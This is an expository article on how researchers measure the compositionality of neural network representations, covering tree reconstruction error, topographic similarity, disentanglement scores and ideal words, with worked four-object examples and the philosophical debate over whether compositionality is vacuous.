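# Measuring the compositionality of neural representations by rebuilding them from chosen parts

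## Representations, parts and rules for combining them

A neural network represents each input as numbers or symbols and does the rest of its computation on that representation. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, represents a photograph as a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector. A language model represents a phrase as a similar vector, and an artificial agent that learns to describe objects to a partner may represent an object as a short string of letters.

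Representations are compositional to the extent that one regular rule assembles them from the representations of simpler parts. Suppose that combining a vector for "red" with a vector for "circle" gives a network's vector for a red circle. If the same "red" vector also helps form the vector for a red square, and the same "circle" vector helps form the vector for a blue circle, the network's representations are compositional with respect to colour and shape. Real networks' representations are usually only approximately compositional. To measure how close they come, researchers typically choose some parts, rebuild the representations from them as accurately as possible, and measure how far the rebuilt versions are from the originals.

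### The principle of compositionality

The idea of compositionality comes from the study of meaning in language. In its usual form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the principle is that what the parts of an expression mean, together with how the expression combines them, fixes what the whole expression means. Someone who knows what "book", "thieves" and "steal" mean, and how English combines them, can understand "book thieves steal". Philosophers often call this Frege's principle, but *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gottlob Frege never explicitly formulated it. His former student Rudolf Carnap did, with artificial languages in mind, and named it after him.

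Linguists and philosophers value the principle because it explains how people understand sentences they have never heard before. Russin and colleagues discuss a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. We could not tell them apart by how they used the hundred sentences. Evans's test was to introduce a new name in one sentence and see whether the speaker then understood it with the other predicates. In principle, one could also look for the rule inside the speaker's head. This is hardly practical with people, but researchers can read a neural network's vectors directly.

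Richard Montague gave the principle a stricter, mathematical form in 1970. For every grammatical rule that joins expressions there must be a matching operation that joins their meanings, so that interpreting the parts and then combining the results gives the meaning of the joined expression. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, carried the condition over to neural networks. Write f for the model, x for an input with parts a and b, and * for an operation that combines two representations. The model is compositional if, for every such x,

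f(x) = f(a) * f(b)

The representation of the whole equals the combined representations of its parts, always using the same operation to combine them. If a part has parts of its own, the same condition applies to it. The full analysis of an input is then a tree, which Andreas calls a derivation. For a green square beside a blue triangle, the tree joins green with square, joins blue with triangle, and then joins the two results.

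A grammar supplies a sentence's tree and a lexicon supplies its word meanings, so it is fairly clear what to put into the equation for a sentence. Vectors come with no grammar or lexicon, and the equation seldom holds exactly for them. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) identify two more problems with the usual definition of compositionality in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*. The definition puts no limit on the function from parts to whole, so even a function that treats every phrase as an idiom would qualify. It also makes compositionality all or nothing, though human language is only mostly compositional.

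### The choices behind a score

To get a graded score out of Montague's condition, somebody has to choose the parts, the composition function (the * in the equation) and a distance that says how badly the equation fails. A small example helps to keep these apart. A model produces a vector of two numbers for each of four objects:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | red | circle | (0, 0) |
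| red square | red | square | (0, 1) |
| blue circle | blue | circle | (1, 0) |
| blue square | blue | square | (1, 1) |

The two middle columns are a labelling, which assigns parts to each input. A person chose these parts independently of the model, and the principle of compositionality does not help in choosing them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* points out that one can treat "sleeps" as a single unit or split it into "sleep" plus present tense, and that the claim of compositionality is conditional on the analysis chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about road signs. A no-left-turn sign has a shape, a colour pattern and an arrow, all of which recur in other signs, but someone has to settle on these as the constituents before anyone can ask whether the system of signs is compositional.

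In practice the parts come from whatever description of the data is to hand. For phrases this is often a syntax tree. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists have parsed by hand, and split each phrase in two where its converted tree branches. Where the researchers generate the data themselves, as in most experiments with communicating agents, they use the factors from which they generated it. Elsewhere they rely on attribute labels. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, described film viewers by gender, age and occupation, words by their roots and suffixes, and sentences by labels such as "location" and "genre". These last labels record that a sentence mentions a place without recording which place,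 so two requests about different cities can have exactly the same parts. Whatever the model's vectors contain about the city then counts as error. (Elmoznino and colleagues propose to infer the parts from the representation itself, by looking for those that compress it best.)

A network may not build its representations from a given part, even if a person can name and detect that part. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares two ways in which neurons could encode coloured shapes. The first uses one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. The second uses a separate neuron for every pair, such as red circles or red squares. A simple classifier could easily read off "red" from the second code, but Olah doubts that this code has a "red" feature at all. Rebuilding distinguishes the two codes better than the classifier does, because no choice of vectors for red, blue, circle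 and square will add up to the code with one neuron per pair.

Addition is the most common composition function, and for the four objects it would mean a colour vector plus a shape vector. Addition ignores order and grouping, so a green square with a blue triangle gets the same sum as a green triangle with a blue square. Andreas therefore used a different function for agents that describe two objects at once, applying one matrix to the first part and another to the second before adding. Liu and Neubig compared several functions, from keeping only one half of the phrase to a small neural network, and chose a weighted sum of the two halves plus a constant. The choice of function can determine the result. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) predicted a Google model's vectors for English compound words from its vectors for the two component words. It scored the predictions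 by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Addition scored 0.852, a fitted linear function 0.922, and multiplication −0.038. The function must still be restricted in some way, because an unrestricted function could reproduce any set of vectors.

The choice of distance matters for similar reasons. Andreas used cosine distance for vectors and a count of mismatched symbols for messages. Guo and colleagues also checked whether the rebuilt vector is nearer to the right original than to any other, which is harder when many originals are close together. Language models' vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated phrases have high cosine similarity. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by dividing each prediction's error by its error against a randomly chosen phrase. Andreas defines tree reconstruction error (TRE) as the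 average distance between the true and rebuilt representations in a dataset. Topographic similarity, the other common score, compares distances among meanings with distances among representations and needs no composition function.

### Fitted vectors and given vectors

Choosing "red" as a part does not determine which vector represents red. There are two common ways to choose that vector, and papers that use the same vocabulary often differ in which one they use.

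Andreas supplies only the names of the parts and fits their vectors. For the four objects, this means finding the vectors for red, blue, circle and square that together best reproduce the table. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, do the same with phrases such as "a green house" and "a blue bike", and call the fitted vectors ideal words. In the simplest version, the ideal word for "green" is the average vector of all the green things minus the average vector of everything. It usually differs from the model's own vector for "green" alone. It also depends on which phrases are included. For example, "green house" can suggest a greenhouse, which is more than a house painted green, so including it shifts the ideal word for "green" in an odd direction.

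Liu and Neubig take the vectors for the parts from the language model itself. They feed it each half of a phrase separately and try to predict the vector of the whole phrase from the two vectors it produces. For the language model BERT, their rule predicts the vector for "green eggs and ham" as 12 times the vector for "green eggs", plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus a constant. They fitted only the weights and the constant. Following Andreas, they call their error "tree reconstruction error", but Andreas's method searches for the vectors of the parts. Andreas states that this search is the only difference between an experiment on two-word phrases in the 2019 paper and earlier work, which took the word vectors from a trained model.

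With the same wholes, rule and distance, the best fitted vectors can never do worse than given ones, because the given vectors are among the candidates in the search. A poor score with the best fitted vectors therefore means that no vectors for those parts would work under that rule, whereas a poor score with given vectors may only mean that the model's vector for an isolated word differs from what the word contributes inside a phrase. A good score is a stronger finding with given vectors than with fitted ones. But given vectors are often unavailable, because each requires an input that consists of the part alone. A model can take the word "red" as input, but a photograph of red without any shape is hard to find, and a film viewer always has other attributes besides age.

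### Held-out combinations

Under addition, fitted vectors for red, blue, circle and square can reproduce the model's vectors for any three of the four objects exactly, whatever those vectors are, because there are four vectors to adjust and only three to match. A perfect fit to three objects is therefore not evidence that the representations are compositional. To test that, we can fit the part vectors on the red circle, the red square and the blue circle, add the resulting vectors for blue and square, and compare the sum with the model's actual vector for the blue square.

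In this example, the blue square is a held-out combination, meaning that the researcher left it out when fitting the measure but kept other objects that are blue or square. If the researcher had left out both blue objects, there would be nothing from which to fit a vector for blue. Guo and colleagues hold out every combination in turn. They remove its row from the tables of attributes and vectors, solve for the attribute vectors using the remaining rows, and predict the missing vector.

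Leaving a combination out of the fit differs from leaving it out of the model's training. Guo and colleagues studied language models that were already trained, and the training data may well have included sentences similar to those left out of the fit. In the communication game, Andreas withheld a third of the possible pairs of objects from the agents' training, then tested how well the agents described those pairs. Guo's procedure tests whether existing vectors follow a pattern, while Andreas's tests what the agents can do, which is closer to what Evans proposed for human speakers.

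### Why researchers measure compositionality

One reason to measure compositionality is to understand what is inside a network. Ten colours and ten shapes make a hundred combinations, but if the representations are additive, twenty vectors describe them all, and the difference grows with each added attribute. Olah regards this as critical for reverse-engineering neural networks, because it replaces an exponential number of cases with a manageable list of components. Trager and colleagues point out that an additive decomposition also saves computation, since a classifier can compare an image with the twenty ideal words and add up the results instead of making a hundred comparisons.

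Another reason to measure compositionality is to predict how a model will handle combinations missing from its training data. Elmoznino and colleagues give the example of a vision model that was trained on images of cows and images of beaches, but never both together, and must represent a cow on a beach. Since k attributes with n values each make nᵏ combinations, no dataset covers more than a small part of them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, found that image models whose representations had more additive structure also did better on unseen combinations. But Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved that a large class of simple learners can fail on new combinations even when their inputs are perfectly compositional,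 either because the task requires more than adding up contributions or because of biases in the training examples.

Researchers who study how languages arise have used such measures for longer. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications on codes that artificial agents develop while solving a task together. Early simulations aimed to explain the origin of human language, while more recent ones often aim to produce agents that communicate usefully with each other and eventually with people. Nobody designs these codes, so researchers have to measure whether one has anything like words. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026), for example, simulated pupils learn a language generation after generation, and the researchers score how systematically each bit of a signal corresponds to one bit of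 its meaning. They also count the distinct signals in use, because a language that gives many meanings the same signal is ambiguous even if it is regular.

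## How the scores are calculated

Each score takes a labelling and a set of representations and returns a number. Some scores compare distances, others measure how reliably a symbol accompanies an attribute, and others rebuild the representations from part vectors and measure the error. These scores can give conflicting results on the same data. The example of red and blue circles and squares is small enough to calculate the scores by hand and show why.

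### Topographic similarity

In a compositional language, expressions with similar meanings tend to look alike. "Large olive pike" and "large olive tench" share most of their words and most of their meaning. In 2006 Brighton and Kirby, in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, turned this observation into a picture. They treated meanings and signals as points in two squares, laid a grid over the meanings and drew where it landed among the signals. The grid stayed recognisable if neighbouring meanings had neighbouring signals, and otherwise became a tangle. Topographic similarity, which later researchers credit to them, puts a number on the same idea:

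1. List every pair of inputs. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four objects make six.
2. Measure the distance between the two meanings in each pair. For lists of attributes this is usually the Hamming distance, the number of attributes on which the two differ.
3. Measure the distance between the two representations. For strings this is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. For vectors it is usually Euclidean or cosine distance.
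4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) compared meanings with a different measure, cosine similarity. Their objects were concepts such as "cat" and "sofa", each described by a vector of 573 ones and zeros for attributes like having a tail. Since similarity is large where distance is small, they reversed the sign of the correlation.

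Among the four objects, four pairs differ in one attribute, and their vectors are 1 apart. The other two pairs differ in both colour and shape, and their vectors are √2 (about 1.41) apart. The distance between vectors rises with the number of differing attributes, so the topographic similarity is 1, the highest possible value.

The score also depends on the correlation coefficient. Lazaridou and colleagues use Spearman's, as do Peters and colleagues in their survey. Spearman's coefficient replaces each distance with its rank in the list, while Pearson's, the main alternative, uses the distances themselves. Suppose we stretch the colour direction tenfold, so that the blue circle moves to (10, 0) and the blue square to (10, 1). Adding a colour vector and a shape vector still gives every representation exactly. But the topographic similarity falls to 0.87 with Spearman's coefficient and to 0.50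 with Pearson's, because the Hamming distance still counts a change of colour and a change of shape as equal.

Topographic similarity does not rebuild the representations from parts, so a low score can have several causes. The representations may lack regular structure, or they may have it but vary much more with some attributes than with others.

### Scores for strings of symbols

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, argued that topographic similarity does too little to distinguish between the ways a language can combine its symbols. When the measure uses edit distance, a language that joins symbols in a fixed order can score the same as one that inserts and deletes them in free order. They therefore proposed two scores that each reward a particular pattern.

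Positional disentanglement is high when each position in a message depends on only one attribute. In "yellow triangle", for instance, the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. The formula is

positional disentanglement = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

where L is the length of the message and sⱼ is the symbol in position j. The entropy H is the number of bits of uncertainty about that symbol, and the mutual information I is how many of those bits disappear once we know an attribute. For each position, a₁ is the attribute with the highest mutual information and a₂ the runner-up. Positions where the symbol never changes are left out.

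In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) call the property behind this score naïve compositionality. A language has it if its symbols independently denote distinct elements of the input. They offer it as a limited but practical alternative to the standard definition, which they consider too permissive to be useful.

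Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula, but replaces the symbol in a position with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message, and averages over the alphabet. It suits languages in which the order of symbols doesn't affect meaning, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats".

*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) compares these scores with several others, including context independence and conflict count. Context independence measures how close each part comes to having its own dedicated symbol. Each part c is matched with the symbol s that has the highest p(c | s), the probability that the part is present given that the symbol is. The score is the average over all parts of p(c | s) times p(s | c), the probability that the symbol is present given that the part is. Synonyms lower the score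 because no single symbol then appears every time the part does.

Conflict count assigns each position in the message to one attribute and finds the most frequent meaning of each symbol in each position. It then counts how often symbols are used with a different meaning, under the assignment of positions that gives the lowest count, so 0 is the best score. Synonyms don't raise the count, because two symbols can have the same most frequent meaning. The count is defined only when messages have the same number of positions as the inputs have attributes.

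Four invented languages for the four objects show how these scores differ. Topographic similarity here uses Hamming and edit distance.

| | Separate letters | Reused letters | Synonym | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | ac | aa | ac | ac |
| red square | ad | ab | ad | ad |
| blue circle | bc | ba | bc | bd |
| blue square | bd | bb | be | bc |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
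| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Context independence | 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Conflict count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the language with reused letters, "a" means red in the first position and circle in the second. Positional disentanglement is perfect, but bag-of-symbols disentanglement is 0 because the number of a's in a message is equally informative about colour and shape. In the third language, "d" and "e" both mean square, and every score except conflict count drops.

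In the language with swapped letters, "c" means circle after "a" but square after "b". A listener who knows this rule can decode every message, so the language is systematic in a sense, yet it does worse on all five scores. Its topographic similarity is negative because the messages for the red circle and the blue square, which have nothing in common, differ by only one letter, while those for the red circle and the blue circle, which share a shape, differ by two.

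### Tree reconstruction error

Tree reconstruction error applies to vectors as well as strings. Andreas calculates it in three steps, where * is the composition function and δ is the distance.

The first step gives every part i an adjustable vector ηᵢ and uses the derivation to build a prediction f̂ for each input:

f̂(i) = ηᵢ for a single part

f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′) for a combination of two derivations d and d′

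For a red circle, the prediction is η_red * η_circle. If the data also include an input with a single part, such as the word "red" alone, its prediction is η_red. The fitted vector must then match the model's representation of "red" and also help predict its representations of phrases that contain the word.

The second step finds the part vectors that bring the predictions as close as possible to the model's actual representations f(x):

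η* = the η that minimises Σᵢ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ))

where dᵢ is the derivation of input xᵢ. If the composition function has adjustable numbers of its own, the same search fits those too. Andreas uses gradient descent, which starts from some initial values and repeatedly changes them by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error.

The last step reads off the scores, first for a single input and then for a dataset of n inputs:

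TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(d)), computed with η*

TRE(dataset) = (1/n) Σᵢ TRE(xᵢ)

The best possible TRE is 0, and there is no fixed worst value because the scale depends on the distance function. A model that gives every input the same representation also gets 0 if the composition function is addition, because the part vectors can be chosen to add up to that representation. A low TRE is therefore informative only if the representations differ from one another.

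Andreas's definition requires the distance δ to be zero only for identical representations. The cosine distance in Andreas's experiments with vectors does not quite satisfy this, because it ignores length. A prediction that points in the same direction as the original but is half as long has a distance of zero.

In the experiments with vectors, Andreas used addition as the composition function. Written out, the two-matrix function for messages about two objects is

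x * y = Ax + By

where the search fits the matrices A and B along with the part vectors. For a green square followed by a blue triangle, with g, s, b and t as the vectors of green, square, blue and triangle, the derivation gives

A(Ag + Bs) + B(Ab + Bt) = AAg + ABs + BAb + BBt

Swapping the two shapes swaps s and t, which changes the result by (A − B)B(s − t). This difference is generally nonzero if A and B are different matrices. If both are the identity, the function is plain addition and the difference is zero.

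The matrices help only when the same part can appear in more than one place. For example, "dog" can come before or after the verb, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and "square" can describe the first object or the second. For single objects with the colour always first, Ax + By does no better than addition, because Ax is another vector for the colour and By is another vector for the shape.

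To apply this to strings, Andreas turns each position into a row of numbers, with a 1 for the letter that occurs there and a 0 for every other letter. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences (the ℓ1 distance), so one wrong letter adds 2. The part vectors may contain fractions, so gradient descent can adjust them. A and B can move letters to other positions but cannot turn one letter into another. The four invented languages have TREs of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, in the order of the table. Reusing letters therefore does not raise TRE, but the synonym and the swapped letters both do.

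Korbak and colleagues also report TRE for strings, with two changes. Their matrices act on all positions and letters at once, so they can replace letters as well as move them. They also measure error by cross-entropy, which treats the rebuilt vector as a set of scores for the possible letters and penalises a low probability for the correct one. The ℓ1 error is zero only if the rebuilt vector equals the letter's code, whereas cross-entropy is close to zero whenever the correct letter outscores the others by a wide margin. Suppose each colour and shape has a number, and each message is the single letter whose place in the alphabet is the sum of the two. Adding part vectors can bring cross-entropy close to zero for this language, but it cannot bring the ℓ1 error to zero. TREs from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same messages.

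### Ideal words

Gradient descent is unnecessary when the composition function is addition and the error is squared Euclidean distance. Trager and colleagues show that averaging gives the best part vectors if every combination of attributes is present.

One complication is that the vectors in a sum are never unique. We could add any vector to both colours and subtract it from both shapes, and every sum would stay the same. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by separating out a common vector u₀ and requiring the vectors for the values of each attribute to sum to zero:

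representation of a blue square ≈ u₀ + u_blue + u_square

The common vector u₀ is the average of all the representations, and subtracting it from the average of the blue objects gives the ideal word u_blue. For the four objects the results are:

- u₀ = (0.5, 0.5)
- u_red = (−0.5, 0) and u_blue = (0.5, 0)
- u_circle = (0, −0.5) and u_square = (0, 0.5)

The blue square comes out as (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0) + (0, 0.5) = (1, 1), which is exactly right. The other three are exact too, so the additive error is 0.

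The averages can also be weighted. Each value of an attribute receives a positive weight α, the weights for one attribute sum to 1, and the weight of a combination is the product of the weights of its values. With bikes and houses in several colours, the ideal word for green becomes

u_green = α_bike · v(green bike) + α_house · v(green house) − u₀

where v is the model's vector for the phrase and u₀ is now the weighted average of all the phrases. A small α_house reduces the influence of "green house" and its second meaning. It reduces the influence of every other house as well, since the weight belongs to the word and not to the phrase.

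Exact additivity can also be tested without fitting. Representations are exactly additive if and only if the difference between any two of them depends only on the attributes in which they differ, so changing red to blue must have the same effect on a square as on a circle. In the example, both changes add (1, 0).

### Regression on a table of attributes

Real data rarely contain every combination. Guo and colleagues labelled each sentence with three or four concepts from a list of 47. This allows nearly 195,000 combinations, but only 90 occurred. They therefore used linear regression, which can estimate the part vectors from the combinations that do occur.

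The method puts the labelling into a table A, with one row for each input and one column for each attribute value. An entry is 1 if the input has that value and 0 otherwise. A second table U holds the model's vectors, one in each row. The aim is to find a table X of attribute vectors such that

AX = U

as nearly as possible. Each row of this equation states that the vectors for an input's attributes should sum to the model's vector for that input. The pseudo-inverse of A gives the solution with the smallest squared error and, if several solutions tie, the one with the smallest numbers. If every combination occurs equally often, the regression and the simple ideal words produce the same rebuilt vectors.

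Before calculating the scores, Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same concepts, reducing 2,458 vectors to 90. They did the same for film viewers, grouping them into 14 combinations of two genders and seven age groups. Averaging removes some of the variation that the labels don't capture, such as which city a sentence mentions. The scores therefore describe group averages and can look better than they would for single sentences.

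For each held-out combination, the researchers compare the predicted vector û with the true vector u in three ways:

- Squared error, ‖û − u‖², is the squared distance between the two vectors. It grows with the scale of the vectors, so it is hard to compare across models.
- Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors.
- Retrieval accuracy is the share of predictions that find the right original. For sentences they counted a success if u was among the five true vectors nearest to û, for words among the ten nearest, and for viewers only if it was the nearest.

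Cosine similarity in particular needs a baseline. Guo and colleagues shuffle the rows of A, so that each vector receives the attributes of some other input, and repeat the whole procedure, typically 100 times. A version of BERT with no training at all reached a cosine similarity of 0.9884 with the correct labels, but it also reached 0.9882 with shuffled ones. To compare the layers of a model, they rescale the score:

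normalised cosine = (real − shuffled) / (1 − shuffled)

This score is 0 if the correct labels do no better than shuffled ones and 1 if the predictions are perfect. It is about 0.02 for the untrained BERT.

Shuffling also shows that a perfect score means little in a very small dataset. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels to the four corners of the square. Eight of these, including the true labelling, put the red circle and the blue square at opposite corners, which gives an additive error of 0. A random labelling therefore has a one in three chance of fitting perfectly.

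Before the regression, Guo and colleagues run a weaker check called canonical correlation analysis. It finds a weighted sum of the attributes and a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further such pairs. A high correlation means that some direction in the vectors tracks the attributes, but not that the attributes account for most of the vector. If 2 coordinates out of 300 encoded colour and shape perfectly and the other 298 encoded something else, the correlations would be perfect, but the reconstruction could still be poor.

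### One object out of place

The scores are easier to interpret once something has gone wrong. Suppose the model places the blue square at (1, 2) instead of (1, 1) and leaves the other three objects alone. Changing red to blue still adds (1, 0) to a circle, but it now adds (1, 1) to a square. The discrepancy, (0, 1), is an interaction, meaning something that the combination contributes beyond its separate parts. New averages give u₀ = (0.5, 0.75), u_blue = (0.5, 0.25) and u_square = (0, 0.75), with the opposite vectors for red and circle. The reconstruction is now:

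| Object | Actual | Rebuilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (0, 0) | (0, −0.25) | (0, 0.25) |
| red square | (0, 1) | (0, 1.25) | (0, −0.25) |
| blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0.25) | (0, −0.25) |
| blue square | (1, 2) | (1, 1.75) | (0, 0.25) |

Each object has a squared error of 0.0625, so the mean squared error is also 0.0625. The total variance, which is the average squared distance of the four vectors from their mean, is 0.9375. The additive model therefore fails to explain 0.0625/0.9375, or about 7%, of the variance.

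We moved only the blue square, but all four errors are the same size because the fit spreads the discrepancy evenly. We would have gotten the same four errors if we had instead moved the red circle up by 1 from its original place, or moved the red square or the blue circle down by 1. The mean squared error measures how far the four objects together are from being additive, and we can't tell from the data which object was moved.

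Other versions of the score do not solve this. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the average TRE is 0.25, but many sets of part vectors achieve it. One set puts all the error on the blue square, another puts it on the red circle, and others divide it among the four objects. The score for an individual object then depends on where the search stops.

Leaving out one object at a time does not help either. The fit to the other three predicts (1, 1) for the blue square and (0, −1) for the red circle. Each prediction is a distance of 1 from the true vector, and the same holds for the remaining two objects. The squared error on every held-out object is therefore 1, which is 16 times the error of the fit to all four. The other readouts give mixed results for the blue square. Its predicted vector has a high cosine similarity to the true one, 0.95, but is equally close to the vectors for the red square,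 the blue circle and the blue square, so retrieval ends in a three-way tie.

Topographic similarity falls much more sharply, from 1 to 0.53 with Spearman's coefficient and 0.48 with Pearson's. The move changes three of the six distances. For example, the distance between the blue square and the blue circle grows from 1 to 2, although they still differ only in shape. The additive fit still explains 93% of the variance, but a reader who saw only the topographic similarity might conclude that most of the structure was gone.

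Exceptions are easier to locate in larger tables. With ten colours and ten shapes, moving one object's representation leaves that object with an error 81% as large as the move. Objects that share its colour or its shape have errors of 9%, and the rest have errors of 1%. The exception therefore stands out if it is the only one, or if the exceptions are few and scattered. If the model represented every blue object except the blue circle in the same unusual way, the fit would absorb most of the change into the vector for blue, and the blue circle would have the largest error.

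## What can be proved about the scores

Once an evaluator has chosen the parts, the composition function and the distance, they can prove without experiments some of what a good or bad score means.

### When the error is zero

TRE is meant to be a graded version of Montague's condition, so the two should agree when the condition holds exactly. Andreas proves that TRE is zero for every input if and only if f(x) = f(a) * f(b) for every input x with parts a and b. If the condition holds, we can use the model's own representation of each part as its part vector, and combining these along the derivation reproduces f(x) exactly. Conversely, if TRE is zero for every input, every f(x) equals its rebuilt version, because the distance is zero only between identical representations. The rebuilt version is a combination of the rebuilt parts, which equal f(a) and f(b), so f(x) = f(a) * f(b).

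This proof assumes that each part is also an input by itself. If the data contain no input for "red" alone, f(red) is undefined, and a TRE of zero shows only that some vectors for the parts would satisfy the equation. With cosine distance, which ignores length, it shows only that the two sides of the equation can be made to point in the same direction.

Whether TRE is zero also depends on the composition function. Andreas points out that if every input has its own derivation, some composition function always gives zero error. We get this function by defining f(a) * f(b) as f(x) for each input x composed of a and b. For the four objects, it is a table with four entries, such as one for red with circle and one for red with square. Such a table fits any four vectors equally well, and it has no entry for a combination outside the data. The evaluator therefore has to choose a restricted function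 in advance.

This argument needs one more condition. Suppose a model has the same vector for "crimson" and "scarlet" but different vectors for "crimson dress" and "scarlet dress". The table would need two different outputs for the same pair of input vectors, which no function can give. *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (Westerståhl, 1998) gives the general condition for languages. A composition function exists if and only if replacing parts with others that have the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. If no two expressions share a meaning, the condition holds automatically. Neural networks rarely give two different inputs exactly the same vector, so in practice an unrestricted function can nearly always achieve a perfect score.

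### The dispute over whether compositionality is empty

Philosophers and linguists were already arguing about this problem in the 1990s. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), proved that every assignment of meanings to a language has a compositional encoding. Let m(s) be the original meaning of an expression s, and let s·t be s followed by t. Zadrozny constructs new meanings μ such that

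μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

Each new meaning is a function, which we can picture as a long table. One entry gives the old meaning of s, and every other entry gives the new meaning of the expression formed by combining s with a particular partner. Zadrozny applies this to the idiom "high seas", which means the open sea. The table for "high" has an entry for "wall" that leads to the expected meaning and an entry for "seas" that leads to the idiomatic one. "High seas" then counts as compositional, as would any other idiom. Zadrozny concluded that the standard definition of compositionality is formally vacuous.

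Westerståhl replied that such proofs avoid the real issue. A serious argument against compositionality starts from two expressions that have the same meaning, but where swapping one for the other changes the meaning of a longer expression. For example, two sentences might be synonymous although John believes one and not the other. Zadrozny's construction removes the problem by giving the two sentences different tables, but there is no other reason to give them different meanings. Westerståhl adds that a much simpler trick, making each expression's new meaning a pair of the expression itself and its old meaning, has the same effect. No two expressions then share a meaning, so the assignment is compositional, but this teaches us nothing about language.

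Ali Kazmi and Jeffry Pelletier objected, also in 1998, that Zadrozny's functions are not the original meanings, even if one can recover the meanings from them. Lappin and Zadrozny answered both replies in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. They note that semanticists routinely represent meanings as functions, and they prove that a variant of the construction gives two expressions the same new meaning whenever the two are interchangeable everywhere. If two expressions seem to mean the same but are not interchangeable, any compositional assignment has to give them different meanings. They argue that forbidding this adds a constraint that the standard definition does not contain.

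The two sides differ more about what belongs in the definition than about the mathematics. The claim that a language is compositional has little content unless the meanings and the grammar are fixed beforehand. Westerståhl makes a similar complaint about an earlier theorem by Theo Janssen, which shows that almost any language can be given a compositional semantics if one invents a new grammar for it. A trained neural network fixes the representations, so an evaluator cannot replace them as Zadrozny replaces meanings. But the evaluator still chooses the composition function and the parts, and complete freedom in choosing either one guarantees a perfect score.

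Zadrozny's remedy is to restrict the composition function. Whether a system is compositional can then depend on how we split its strings into parts, even if the strings and their meanings stay the same. For example, we can split the numeral 237 into 23 and 7, or into 2 and 37. With the first kind of split, we can find the value of any numeral by multiplying the first part by ten and adding the second. With the second kind, the leading 2 is worth 200 in 237 but only 20 in 27, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right answer every time. In fact no function of any kind does, because the grammar in the example allows numerals to begin with zero. "7" and "07" both stand for seven, yet putting a 2 in front gives 27 in one case and 207 in the other.

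### Tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity

A low TRE limits how far apart two representations can be. Suppose that no input has a TRE above ε. Let Δ be the tree-edit distance between two derivations, which is the number of parts that one has to replace, insert or delete to turn one into the other. Andreas proves that

δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε

To see why, consider a route from f(x) to f(x′) by way of their rebuilt versions. The first and last steps, between an original and its rebuilt version, are each at most ε long. The middle step changes one part at a time. The theorem assumes that any two part vectors are at most 1 apart, and that each is at most 1 from the identity element, which for addition is the zero vector. Replacing or deleting a part therefore moves a part vector by at most 1. A further assumption is that the distance between two combinations is never more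 than the sum of the distances between their corresponding parts, which is true of addition with Euclidean distance. (In the definition of Δ as printed, identical parts cost 1 and different parts 0, but the proof needs the reverse.)

With suitable part vectors, the four objects satisfy these conditions with ε = 0. The bound is then 1 for objects that differ in one attribute and 2 for objects that differ in both, while the actual distances are 1 and about 1.41. The argument fails for cosine distance, because the distance between two vectors can exceed the sum of their distances to a third. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments in which Andreas compared vectors by cosine distance.

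The theorem also works in only one direction. Inputs with similar derivations must have similar representations, but inputs with very different derivations may have them too. Andreas mentions a system that represents arithmetic expressions by their results, which would give 1 + 6 and 3 + 4 the same representation. A low TRE therefore does not guarantee a high topographic similarity.

We can build an extreme case from the four objects. Let red and circle be 0 and blue and square be 1, and represent each object by the sum. The red circle gets 0, the red square and the blue circle both get 1, and the blue square gets 2. TRE is zero because every representation is the sum of its parts. But topographic similarity is zero too, because the pairs that differ in one attribute are all 1 apart, and the two pairs that differ in both are 2 and 0 apart, which also averages to 1.

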